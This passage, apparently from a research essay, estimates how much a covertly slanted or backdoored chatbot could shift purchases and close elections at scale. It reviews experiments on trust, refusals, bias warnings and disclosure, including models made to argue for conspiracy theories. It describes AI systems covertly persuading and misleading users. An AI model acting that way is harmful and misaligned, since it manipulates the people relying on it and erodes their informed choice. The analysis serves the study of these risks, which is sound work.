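In the earlier example, 100 of the retailer's monthly requests named the machine. If each came from a different customer, a shift of 1 point would change one purchase a month and a shift of 20 points would change 20. More than a billion people now use AI. If one chatbot served a billion of them and one in a thousand asked about the machine, a shift of 1 point would change 10,000 decisions and a shift of 20 points would change 200,000.

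The 1 point from Velez and colleagues already includes *e* if it is an average over everyone who used the covert chatbot, whether or not they raised the policy. In that case, applying it to a billion users would mean ten million changed answers. That calculation assumes that one attacker controls a model everybody uses, that nobody discovers the slant in eight weeks, and that users everywhere behave like the participants. The assumption about discovery is especially doubtful because a larger audience contains more people who test models and compare their answers.

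Small shifts can decide close elections. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point, about the same as the covert chatbot's effect. In a two-candidate race, moving 1% of all voters from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points. If only a tenth of voters used the attacked system, the same shift among them would change it by 0.2 points.

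*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that strong laboratory results have not turned into persuasion outside the laboratory, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuasive ability is hard to turn into real-world influence. The lack of observed persuasion is good evidence against large effects on public opinion, which would be hard to miss. It is weaker evidence against an attack on a single company, because a manufacturer that lost a few per cent of its sales would have many likelier explanations than a slanted chatbot.

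### Trust, measured and predicted

Being misled does not by itself make people trust an assistant less. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans. Participants whose model argued for the theory reported more trust in AI than those whose model argued against it. Later corrections reversed the change in belief.

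In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, refusals did not make people distrust the system's other answers. Participants judged those answers equally accurate whether the system had refused zero, two or four times. However, participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower overall.

Trust falls when people see evidence of a fault or hear about one. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments began with high trust and reduced it only after seeing that the assistant was wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message beforehand, indicating that the model was biased against their party, made the conversation 28% less persuasive. People who saw it pushed back more and were less receptive.

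A general warning may not protect users. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion on British policy questions. One of its disclosures was much more specific than a general warning, because it showed people the chatbot's instructions. An operator who discovers a backdoor might likewise help its users more by naming the affected subject than by announcing that some answers may have been unreliable.

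Other claims about lost trust are predictions. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign's chatbot had contacted them. Their disapproval shows how they expect to feel, which may differ from how they would act. Zheng and colleagues warn that frustrated users may abandon a system, but they cite earlier research for this, and their own participants only rated how willing they would be to use the system again. None of these experiments followed real users after an incident such as the changes to Grok's prompt. Measuring the effect of such an incident would require records of how much people used and relied on the assistant before and after the news, and the same records for a similar assistant that had no incident.

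In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT corrected mistaken beliefs, and a one-sentence warning about bias made the corrections less effective without any attack on the model. A manufacturer that wants customers to ignore an assistant's honest criticism of its coffee machine could therefore get some of the benefit of an attack by spreading a rumour that a rival has poisoned the model.
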